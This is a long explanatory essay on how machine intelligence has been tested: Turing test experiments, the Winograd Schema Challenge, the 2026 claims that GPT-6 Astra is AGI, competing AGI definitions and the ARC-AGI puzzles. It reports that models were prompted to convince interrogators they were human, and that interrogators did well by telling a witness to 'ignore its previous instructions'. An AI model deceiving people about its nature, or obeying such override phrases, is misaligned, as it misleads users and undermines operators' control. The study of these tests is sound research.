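Jones and Bergen gave every language model instructions, called a *prompt*, which said that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included background such as recent news. In some games they added a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention.

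The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. A score of 50 per cent means they did no better than guessing.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
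| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human nearly three times in four when paired with a real person. That is a pass by any reasonable reading of Turing, about 25 years later than he expected. A 2026 article in *Nature* uses the result to argue that general intelligence has already arrived. Dreyfus's answer to Dennett still holds, because Dreyfus had made an exception for machines that simulate neurons.

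The scores also show that 70 per cent would be a poor pass mark. GPT-4.5 met it even without the persona, as interrogators were then right only 64 per cent of the time. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, missed it by only seven points, with interrogators right 77 per cent of the time. Gullibility doesn't explain all of ELIZA's success, since some interrogators judged it human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

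Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, more than they used any other approach, and in half of the games they asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences. They asked questions testing knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent of games. When interrogators decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right, so feigning ignorance helps a machine pass, much as Turing had said about arithmetic. Interrogators were most successful when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports Bergen's view that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and the transcripts support that view.

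### Longer games, Finnish and speech

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with fifteen-minute games. They recruited 205 new participants, who played 396 games with nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The extra time seems to have helped people spot ELIZA but not the language models.

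Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish because much less Finnish than English is available for training, and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in the country, had found it hard to pass as majority Finns in a similar game. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In 36 games against ChatGPT 5.2, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. That is too few games to rule out that similar judges would be right about two-thirds of the time, but the result gives no sign that the extra time helped them.

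Many of the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They gave this reason for 23 of their interim judgements, of which 2 were right and 15 wrong. In an earlier test among rock climbers, by contrast, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Speech is still harder for machines than typed text. Turing had the answers typed so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a version of the test using spoken dialogues, in which human judges were correct about 73 per cent of the time.

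### Which objections to the Turing test were new

Most of the objections to these results long predate them. Segersven and Henttonen trace the complaint that a machine might pass by surface mimicry to Searle in 1980 and the philosopher Ned Block in 1981. By 2012 Levesque and colleagues had criticised the test's short conversations, evasive answers and reward for deception. Repeating these objections now is therefore not moving the goalposts. The longer games partly address the complaint about short conversations. Searle and Block were concerned with what happens inside the machine, so no number of successful conversations would answer their objections.

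The objection about the persona is new, because it applies to language models in particular. Jones and Bergen replied that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail by admitting to being an AI. That seems right, but people had still worked out how a machine should behave to seem human. The Finnish experiment largely removes this difficulty. Segersven and Henttonen described the test to ChatGPT and asked it to write the prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. The persona ChatGPT wrote was an ordinary Finn aged between 18 and 35 who wrote in incomplete sentences and sometimes forgot things.

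According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), language models have passed only a very simple version of the test, and Turing's real aim was to measure deeper abilities such as reasoning, abstraction and adaptability. This argument comes closer to moving the goalposts, because Turing specified a game and did not list further abilities that a winner must have. But it has some justification, because he chose a question-and-answer format that could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators used it to test knowledge or reasoning.

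### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test that a machine could not pass by dodging questions. In 2011 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972. Levesque's best-known schema begins with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." People asked what is too big choose the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase.

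A rule such as "choose the first thing mentioned" gets one version right and the other wrong. A contestant sees only one version of each pair, picked at random, so such rules score 50 per cent on average. Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude sentences whose answers word associations would give away. They rejected one about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since a program could discover that pills cannot be pregnant by counting which words occur together. They thought the remaining sentences required knowledge that the text doesn't state, such as that an object won't go into a container if the object is too big or the container too small. They described the test as "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text would probably not help much.

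"The Winograd Schema Challenge" also committed to what success would mean. Its new test was meant to be as good as Turing's in this respect: we would say that a person who passed it was thinking.

Several colleagues warned the organisers that the challenge would not work. Hofstadter had become much more cautious since his 1979 guess about chess. In a February 2011 email to Davis, which Kocijan and colleagues reprint, he predicted that the challenge would produce ultra-clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Two months later Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack it. Craig Boutilier asked in 2012 whether success would convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers.

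### From guessing to 90 per cent

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016, with a prize of $25,000. To win, a program had to score at least 90 per cent in each of two rounds and come within five points of human performance. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six programs. The first round consisted of 60 pronoun problems, mostly taken from books and other published texts. The best score was 58 per cent, even after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the files. No program reached the second round, which would have used the actual schemas. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* reports that when the organisers tried a larger pool of both kinds of problem on 21 people, 91 per cent of the answers matched the intended ones.

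Progress after that was very quick. The first system to beat chance on Levesque and Davis's collection of 285 sentences scored 57.1 per cent in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5 per cent on the first 273 of those sentences. Kocijan was then a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted. By November another team had reached 90.1 per cent.

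The successful programs were language models trained on very large amounts of text and then on similar puzzles. A language model can solve a schema by putting each candidate in place of the pronoun and choosing the more probable sentence. Nobody had to write down any facts about trophies or suitcases. Levesque had expected a program to need such knowledge because people use it, but the programs either found the right answers another way or picked up enough of the knowledge from text.

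### Why the organisers were not convinced

Kocijan, Davis and Morgenstern, the last two of whom had helped to launch the challenge, argued that a program could beat it without having common sense. They thought the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately measure that ability.

Some of the sentences were faulty because common word associations gave away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people speak of repairing roofs far more often than trees. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2018 count of 37 such sentences among the 273. That is too few to explain the final result. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent, close to the best result of 2018. To reach 90 per cent, it would also have to get nearly nine in ten of the other sentences right.

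Two other findings matter more. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and others marked the answers more strictly and changed the training and the form of the task to remove hidden clues, and the scores of existing models dropped significantly. Ortiz had wanted models to be checked on their explanations, and models that chose the right answer often failed to give, or even recognise, the right explanation. Someone who understands why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase can use the same knowledge to pack a box or follow a film in which somebody packs one, but a model trained to resolve pronouns might not be able to use what it has learned for anything else.

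The organisers changed their own standard, but they did well by the test for a legitimate change of criterion. They named the missing ability without mentioning machines, they had evidence that the models lacked it, and they admitted that their critics had been right in 2011. Objections to the narrowness of the task and the lack of explanations were on record years before any program succeeded, but the evidence about training and marking came afterwards.

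### Where models stand on common sense

The evidence from 2022 is now old. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that better tests might ask a machine to read a long document and answer questions about it in its own words, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use language models for both every day, though the models can still make mistakes that few people would make.

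SimpleBench, a more recent test of common sense, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations. Many are trick questions, written to be easy for people and hard for language models. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 41.7 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 per cent by November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 81.9 per cent in 2026. According to the AI website Tabbit, its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, passed the human average with 86.6 per cent.

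That average is an unreliable baseline, because the nine people answered only some of the questions, according to *SimpleBench*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Small or careless measurements of people can overstate or understate their ability. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that language models lagged behind people in understanding very simple statements, and finds that the earlier researchers had overestimated the people and underestimated the models. The most difficult questions invited a reasonable inference beyond the literal words, and both people and the weaker models struggled with them.

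## Declaring general intelligence in 2026

Chess championships, typed conversations and puzzles about pronouns were each used as tests of general intelligence. In September 2026 two leading AI executives said that general intelligence had arrived, but neither gave a test for it.

### The week of Astra

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that can operate other software on a user's behalf. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and ended his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. But he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out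 GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

Brockman had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI's founders had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all", and AGI had become "this blurry thing". He expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

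On Sunday Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark scores and did not use the term AGI, but Brockman reposted Huang's message and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

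The same Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. His essay is compatible with Huang's post, although The Next Web treats them as opposite readings of the same model. A machine could be generally intelligent even if its makers were not ready for it.

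Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had questioned whether AlphaZero started from a blank slate, objected at once. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", which felt to him like "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly did, but that doesn't make his claim false. The missing definition is a worse fault, because nobody can check the claim without one. Four days later, the AGI Society, a research association, reached the same view of both executives in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and added that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

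### What the definitions ask for

The physicist Mark Gubrud coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition of AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and that can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions mostly dropped the comparison with the brain but kept the one with what people can do. Four have been especially prominent.

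| Definition | Range of tasks | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, and highly autonomous |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2023) | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | For "Competent" AGI, the median skilled adult |
| Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult |
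| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | The full range of human cognition | Includes the most creative human achievements |

OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has also described AGI more loosely, as systems generally smarter than humans. Press reports of the briefing used this looser version, which is harder to test than the Charter's.

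The closest available measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

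Neither score amounts to "most", and Astra's is well short. The index is also more lenient than the Charter. An agent only has to match the freelancer, whereas the Charter requires it to do better, and the projects include no nursing, plumbing or other in-person work. On the other hand, one bad file can make an otherwise good long project fail, and much paid work consists of shorter tasks. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one that tests whether a model can automate multi-step procedures. Those scores measure the share of tasks Astra could do, not whether it did them better than an office worker would.

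Autonomy is a separate requirement and is harder to score. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that it succeeded but that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". By the Charter's definition, AGI had not arrived when Brockman spoke or by early December.

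Halperin prefers to look at interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, they would demand higher returns for lending, and he reckons that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real rates. The growth the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talk about would put those rates near 10 per cent, far above their actual level. His method measures investors' expectations of AI, which can be wrong. It is also a poor measure of ability, since a machine could match people at most work for years before companies reorganised around it.

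The DeepMind researchers graded systems separately on how general they are and how well they perform, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists the grades as "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". A general system is Emerging if it does about as well as an unskilled person, Competent if it reaches the median of skilled adults, and Expert if it reaches the top tenth. In their 2023 paper, the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals Emerging, and thought Competent came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

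Astra's grade depends on which tasks one counts. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which is far above the median mathematician. On the Remote Labor Index it matched skilled adults about one time in five. The scheme requires competence at most tasks in a wide range but doesn't list them, so reasonable people could disagree about whether Astra is Competent. Still, the scheme makes clear what they would be disagreeing about, and Huang's post does not.

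For over a century, psychologists have given people large batteries of mental tests and used the pattern of scores to work out which abilities tend to go together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from the best-supported theory based on such tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, described the dispute over such measures months before Astra's release.

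The total can be misleading, because a machine with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90 even though it could never learn a colleague's name or remember yesterday's work. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Developers compensate by letting a model keep written notes or read a lot of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which hide the missing ability but don't supply it.

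Brockman disagrees. In the Stratechery interview he said that it matters little whether a system keeps its memories in its network or in a scratchpad, provided it learns and adapts as people would expect, and that the scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far". He has a point, since scientists rely on notebooks too. But scientists also improve with practice in ways they can't write down, so the question is whether a model with notes gets better at a job over months. Memory clearly affects Astra's performance. It scored 62.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, depending on whether the harness, the software around the model, preserved its reasoning between requests.

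**The full range of human cognition.** Hassabis sets the highest bar of the four. He counts everything the human brain has shown to be possible, including its rarest feats, and has asked whether a machine that knew only what Einstein knew could have come up with general relativity. He wants machines that can think of new questions as well as solve problems others have stated. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Very few people would be able to solve that problem, but mathematicians had posed it long before. The AGI Society also points out that OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check the proof, which still faced independent scrutiny, so the proof doesn't show that Astra could solve such a problem.

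Hardly any individual person meets Hassabis's standard. That makes it an unfair test if AGI means a machine as intelligent as a human being, though it is fair if AGI means a machine that could replace all of humanity's thinking.

### When a contract needed a definition

The lack of an agreed definition of AGI was a legal problem for OpenAI and Microsoft. After Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI stated on its website that its board would decide when it had attained AGI and that Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute any declaration.

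In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Lawyers could apply this test, but profit is a very poor proxy for general intelligence because it depends on prices and competitors as well as on what a product can do. Halperin told Roytburg that competition might make AI companies resemble Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. If so, a machine able to do any job might never earn enough to pass. A popular product with narrow abilities could also pass.

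In October 2025 the companies jointly announced changes to the arrangement. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. Then in April 2026 the companies removed AGI from the payment terms. By September Brockman could say that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI without affecting what it owed Microsoft or needing a panel of experts to agree.

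### The case in Nature

Academics had already made a fuller argument than either executive. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature* that February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that the large language models of the day were generally intelligent. The four come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiment.

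They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They do not require perfection, mastery of every subject or superhuman ability, because no individual person meets those conditions, nor do they require a system to work like a brain. They judge machines as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence from behaviour rather than relying on a single decisive test. In a summary published by their university, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals in student olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that nobody demands the third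 before calling a person intelligent.

Most of the comment consists of replies to objections, and the usual reply is that the same complaint would disqualify a person. Language models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so the lack of a body is not disqualifying either. Language models act only when somebody prompts them, but the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when consulted. They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year.

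Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of finding a new thing that machines cannot do whenever machines manage the last one. This goalpost complaint is fair only against people who had treated the earlier task as sufficient. Chen and colleagues criticise business leaders too, for asking more of a machine than of any employee by demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or profits.

### Replies to the Nature comment

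Philosophers replied quickly under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines AGI by what humans can do, but then dismisses the demand for a body as an "anthropocentric bias". Many human tasks involve moving about, Story wrote, so a disembodied alien might be intelligent and still not have AGI as the comment defines it. He seems right about the inconsistency. Limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as the DeepMind researchers did, would fix it but make the claim smaller.

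Tim Maudlin objected to judging by behaviour at all. Suppose a machine looked up its replies in an enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. When another commenter asked whether results alone could ever persuade him, Maudlin said no. He thinks we can justifiably infer intelligence from another person's behaviour because we know the person produces it in roughly the way we do, and we know a language model does not.

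Maudlin's argument resembles the one Block made in 1981, so he has not moved any goalposts. It establishes that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but not that language models lack it. The models are far too small to contain such a table, so they must be producing their answers in some other way. His view, like that of the essayist in The American Scholar, implies no limit on what machines will be able to do.

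It is at least plausible, Will Conner wrote, that general intelligence requires autonomy, meaning that a system forms new goals in new situations and pursues them adaptively, and a remark about the Oracle of Delphi hardly refutes that. The *Nature* article had conceded that present models do not form independent goals. OpenAI's Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, so a model could be AGI by the article's standard but not by the Charter's.

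Elisa Freschi thought the chess comparison missed the point about learning. A child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs, which suggests to her that the child recognises patterns while the model relies on quantity. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepted the difference in quantity but doubted that it made the two processes incomparable. The difference matters in practice because a system that needs millions of examples will struggle with any job for which only a few exist.

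### Earlier claims and other objections

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had announced the arrival of AGI in October 2023, nearly three years before Huang. They argued in *Noema* magazine that generality was the property to look for, and that language models already had it because they could do tasks nobody had trained them to do. They compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many faults.

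After Astra's release, Agüera y Arcas repeated the case to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He said that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Predicting the next word well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, although it sounds like a narrow task. Defining AGI by generality is coherent, and it explains why some people think AGI arrived some time ago. But the definition sets no minimum level of performance, so people can't use it to judge whether a machine could do their job.

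Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser that today's systems do not qualify. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact and would learn and reason better, despite having read far less than a person. No human would meet this standard. Lake and colleagues had made a similar demand of game-playing programs, but they asked only for roughly human efficiency.

Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. This is a rather odd objection to AGI, because a machine that could do everything an experienced AI researcher does, and faster, would meet most of the definitions above. Goertzel's better point is that he finds Astra lacks a creative spark.

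The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the question. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for an assortment of unrelated technologies, and that intelligence is not a single quantity that anyone could build into a machine. They trace the idea of intelligence as a single quantity to intelligence testing and its history of racism. On their view, Huang's announcement has too little meaning to be false, and the same would apply to a prediction that AGI will never come.

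Some researchers who take the technology more seriously also want to drop the term. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sort the definitions of AGI and find that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends multiple, more specific goals. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, though OpenAI's president used the term a year later.

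### Standards that moved up and down

Huang has lowered his own standard for AGI. In 2023 he defined it as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and expected it within five years, according to Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI says a lot* (2026). In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him another definition, a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think it's now." Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that he then qualified this by saying, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," so an app that was briefly popular would be enough. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. By September he was no longer using any definition of AGI.

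OpenAI's standard has loosened in a similar way. Its Charter committed the company to a checkable claim about work, while its president, Greg Brockman, now lets each reader decide whether AGI has arrived. He may sincerely believe that it has, but if every reader chooses a threshold, no evidence could show that he was wrong.

The consultancy Forrester blames the sceptics in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, accusing Marcus of helping to write the 2025 definition based on a well-educated adult and then switching to ten harder tasks from a bet with the researcher Miles Brundage. But Marcus and Brundage published their list in December 2024, ten months before the definition and well before Astra, so Marcus did not invent new demands after a machine had met his old ones.

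Forrester is right, however, that the list asks for a lot. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do. Musser found more widely that the idea of general intelligence was merging into that of superhuman intelligence. Agüera y Arcas complained that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. Anyone who once used the term to mean ordinary human breadth and now uses it to mean genius has raised the standard, and would need a reason that passes the test for a legitimate change.

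To its credit, Forrester set its criteria in advance, in August 2025. But the first of its four stages of AGI only requires a system to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". It is odd to call such a system general, and it would not count as autonomous under the Charter either. Setting a standard early helps keep it from being moved, but the standard can still be too low.

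In 2026, some prominent people made the definition of AGI easier for machines to meet, and four academics argued in a leading journal that machines had already met it. The prediction that people will always refuse to call a machine intelligent, whatever it does, is therefore already false for some people.

### Driving to the Bay Area

People may also disagree more about AGI because they are closer to it. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares this to driving to the Bay Area, the cluster of cities around San Francisco. For someone setting out from the far side of the country, "the Bay Area" is a precise enough destination, because the route is the same whichever city they want to reach. Near the end of the drive it is no longer precise enough, because San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose are in different directions and they have to choose one.

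When OpenAI wrote its Charter in 2018, no machine could hold a sensible conversation for long, and none met any definition of AGI. So nobody had to choose between defining it by economic value, the median skilled adult or the full range of human cognition. Now a model can meet Chen and colleagues' definition but not the Charter's, and people who agreed for years find that they meant different things by AGI.

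*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, uses a similar comparison with a holiday in New York to draw a stronger conclusion, that arguments about AGI suggest we have nearly arrived. Travellers who are far away agree to buy tickets to New York, and they argue about theatres only once they are in Times Square. One reader replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, which doesn't suggest that it is near. The reader has a point, because people disagree about a destination both when they are close to it and when nobody has ever known where it is. Tracking how far machines have come requires a measure that stays the same while they improve. The Remote Labor Index, on which the best score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, is therefore a better guide than the argument over the name.

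## Tests, bets and open problems fixed in advance

Besides the Remote Labor Index, people have fixed other standards in advance, including several sets of puzzles, a public bet and the famous unsolved problems of mathematics. Anyone can check whether a machine met one of these standards and whether the people who set it then changed their minds.

### Measuring how efficiently a machine learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar game equally well, one after ten practice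 games and the other after ten million. On Chollet's definition, the program that needed ten games is far more intelligent.

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every square correct. In one of the original puzzles, green squares lie scattered on a black background, and the only change is that black squares walled in by green turn yellow. Green squares that touch only at their corners still make a wall, but if the wall has a gap, the squares inside stay black. Most people spot this quickly. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little. Solvers need only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

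Chollet wrote in 2019 that if a program solved these puzzles as well as people do, we could teach it a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He also admitted he had not yet shown that a good score predicted ability at anything else.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

| Version | Released | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3: 75.7% or 87.5% (December 2024) |
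| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3: about 3% (2025) | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-5.5: 0.43% (2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The first version lasted five years, until December 2024, when an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1-preview, scored 75.7 per cent within the official spending limit and 87.5 per cent with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance. But he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he pointed out that he and his colleagues had been saying all year that the benchmark was not a conclusive test for AGI. He predicted that o3 might score below 30 per cent on the next version. He also said that AGI will have arrived, and there will be no need for new versions, once nobody can invent tasks that are easy for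 ordinary people but hard for AI.

His prediction about the second version was right. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3 per cent, while the average person who took the test scored about 60. The best entry in that year's prize competition reached 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies the year's main advance as the "refinement loop", in which a program repeatedly proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and revises it. This suits ARC puzzles because a program can test any proposed rule on the example pairs before it answers.

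The third version replaced the grids with short turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and found that people could solve every game. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent.

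OpenAI thought the official harness was partly responsible for models' poor results on ARC-AGI-3, because it kept a model's notes from one move to the next but discarded the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when OpenAI used its own harness, which kept the reasoning and condensed long sessions.

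ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, and 99.9 per cent at best. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

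The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the higher score as suspect. That seems too harsh, because the harness contained no knowledge of the games, and a person playing them also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The lower score is still better for comparing companies' models, because they all get the same interface. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not do.

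Astra also used fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had calculated that median only from players who finished the level. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it acknowledged that this was no longer so. This result matters more than the score because efficiency is what Chollet wanted to measure. But his definition also accounts for what a system knew at the start, and Astra had been trained on far more text than any human player has read, so using fewer moves does not by itself make it a more efficient learner in Chollet's full sense.

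When ARC Prize launched the third version, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it said the same after Astra's. Its reasons would apply to any player: the games are small, their rules never vary and each has a definite end, unlike most situations outside a game. So ARC Prize did not move the goalposts. It replaced the puzzles twice but kept its definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

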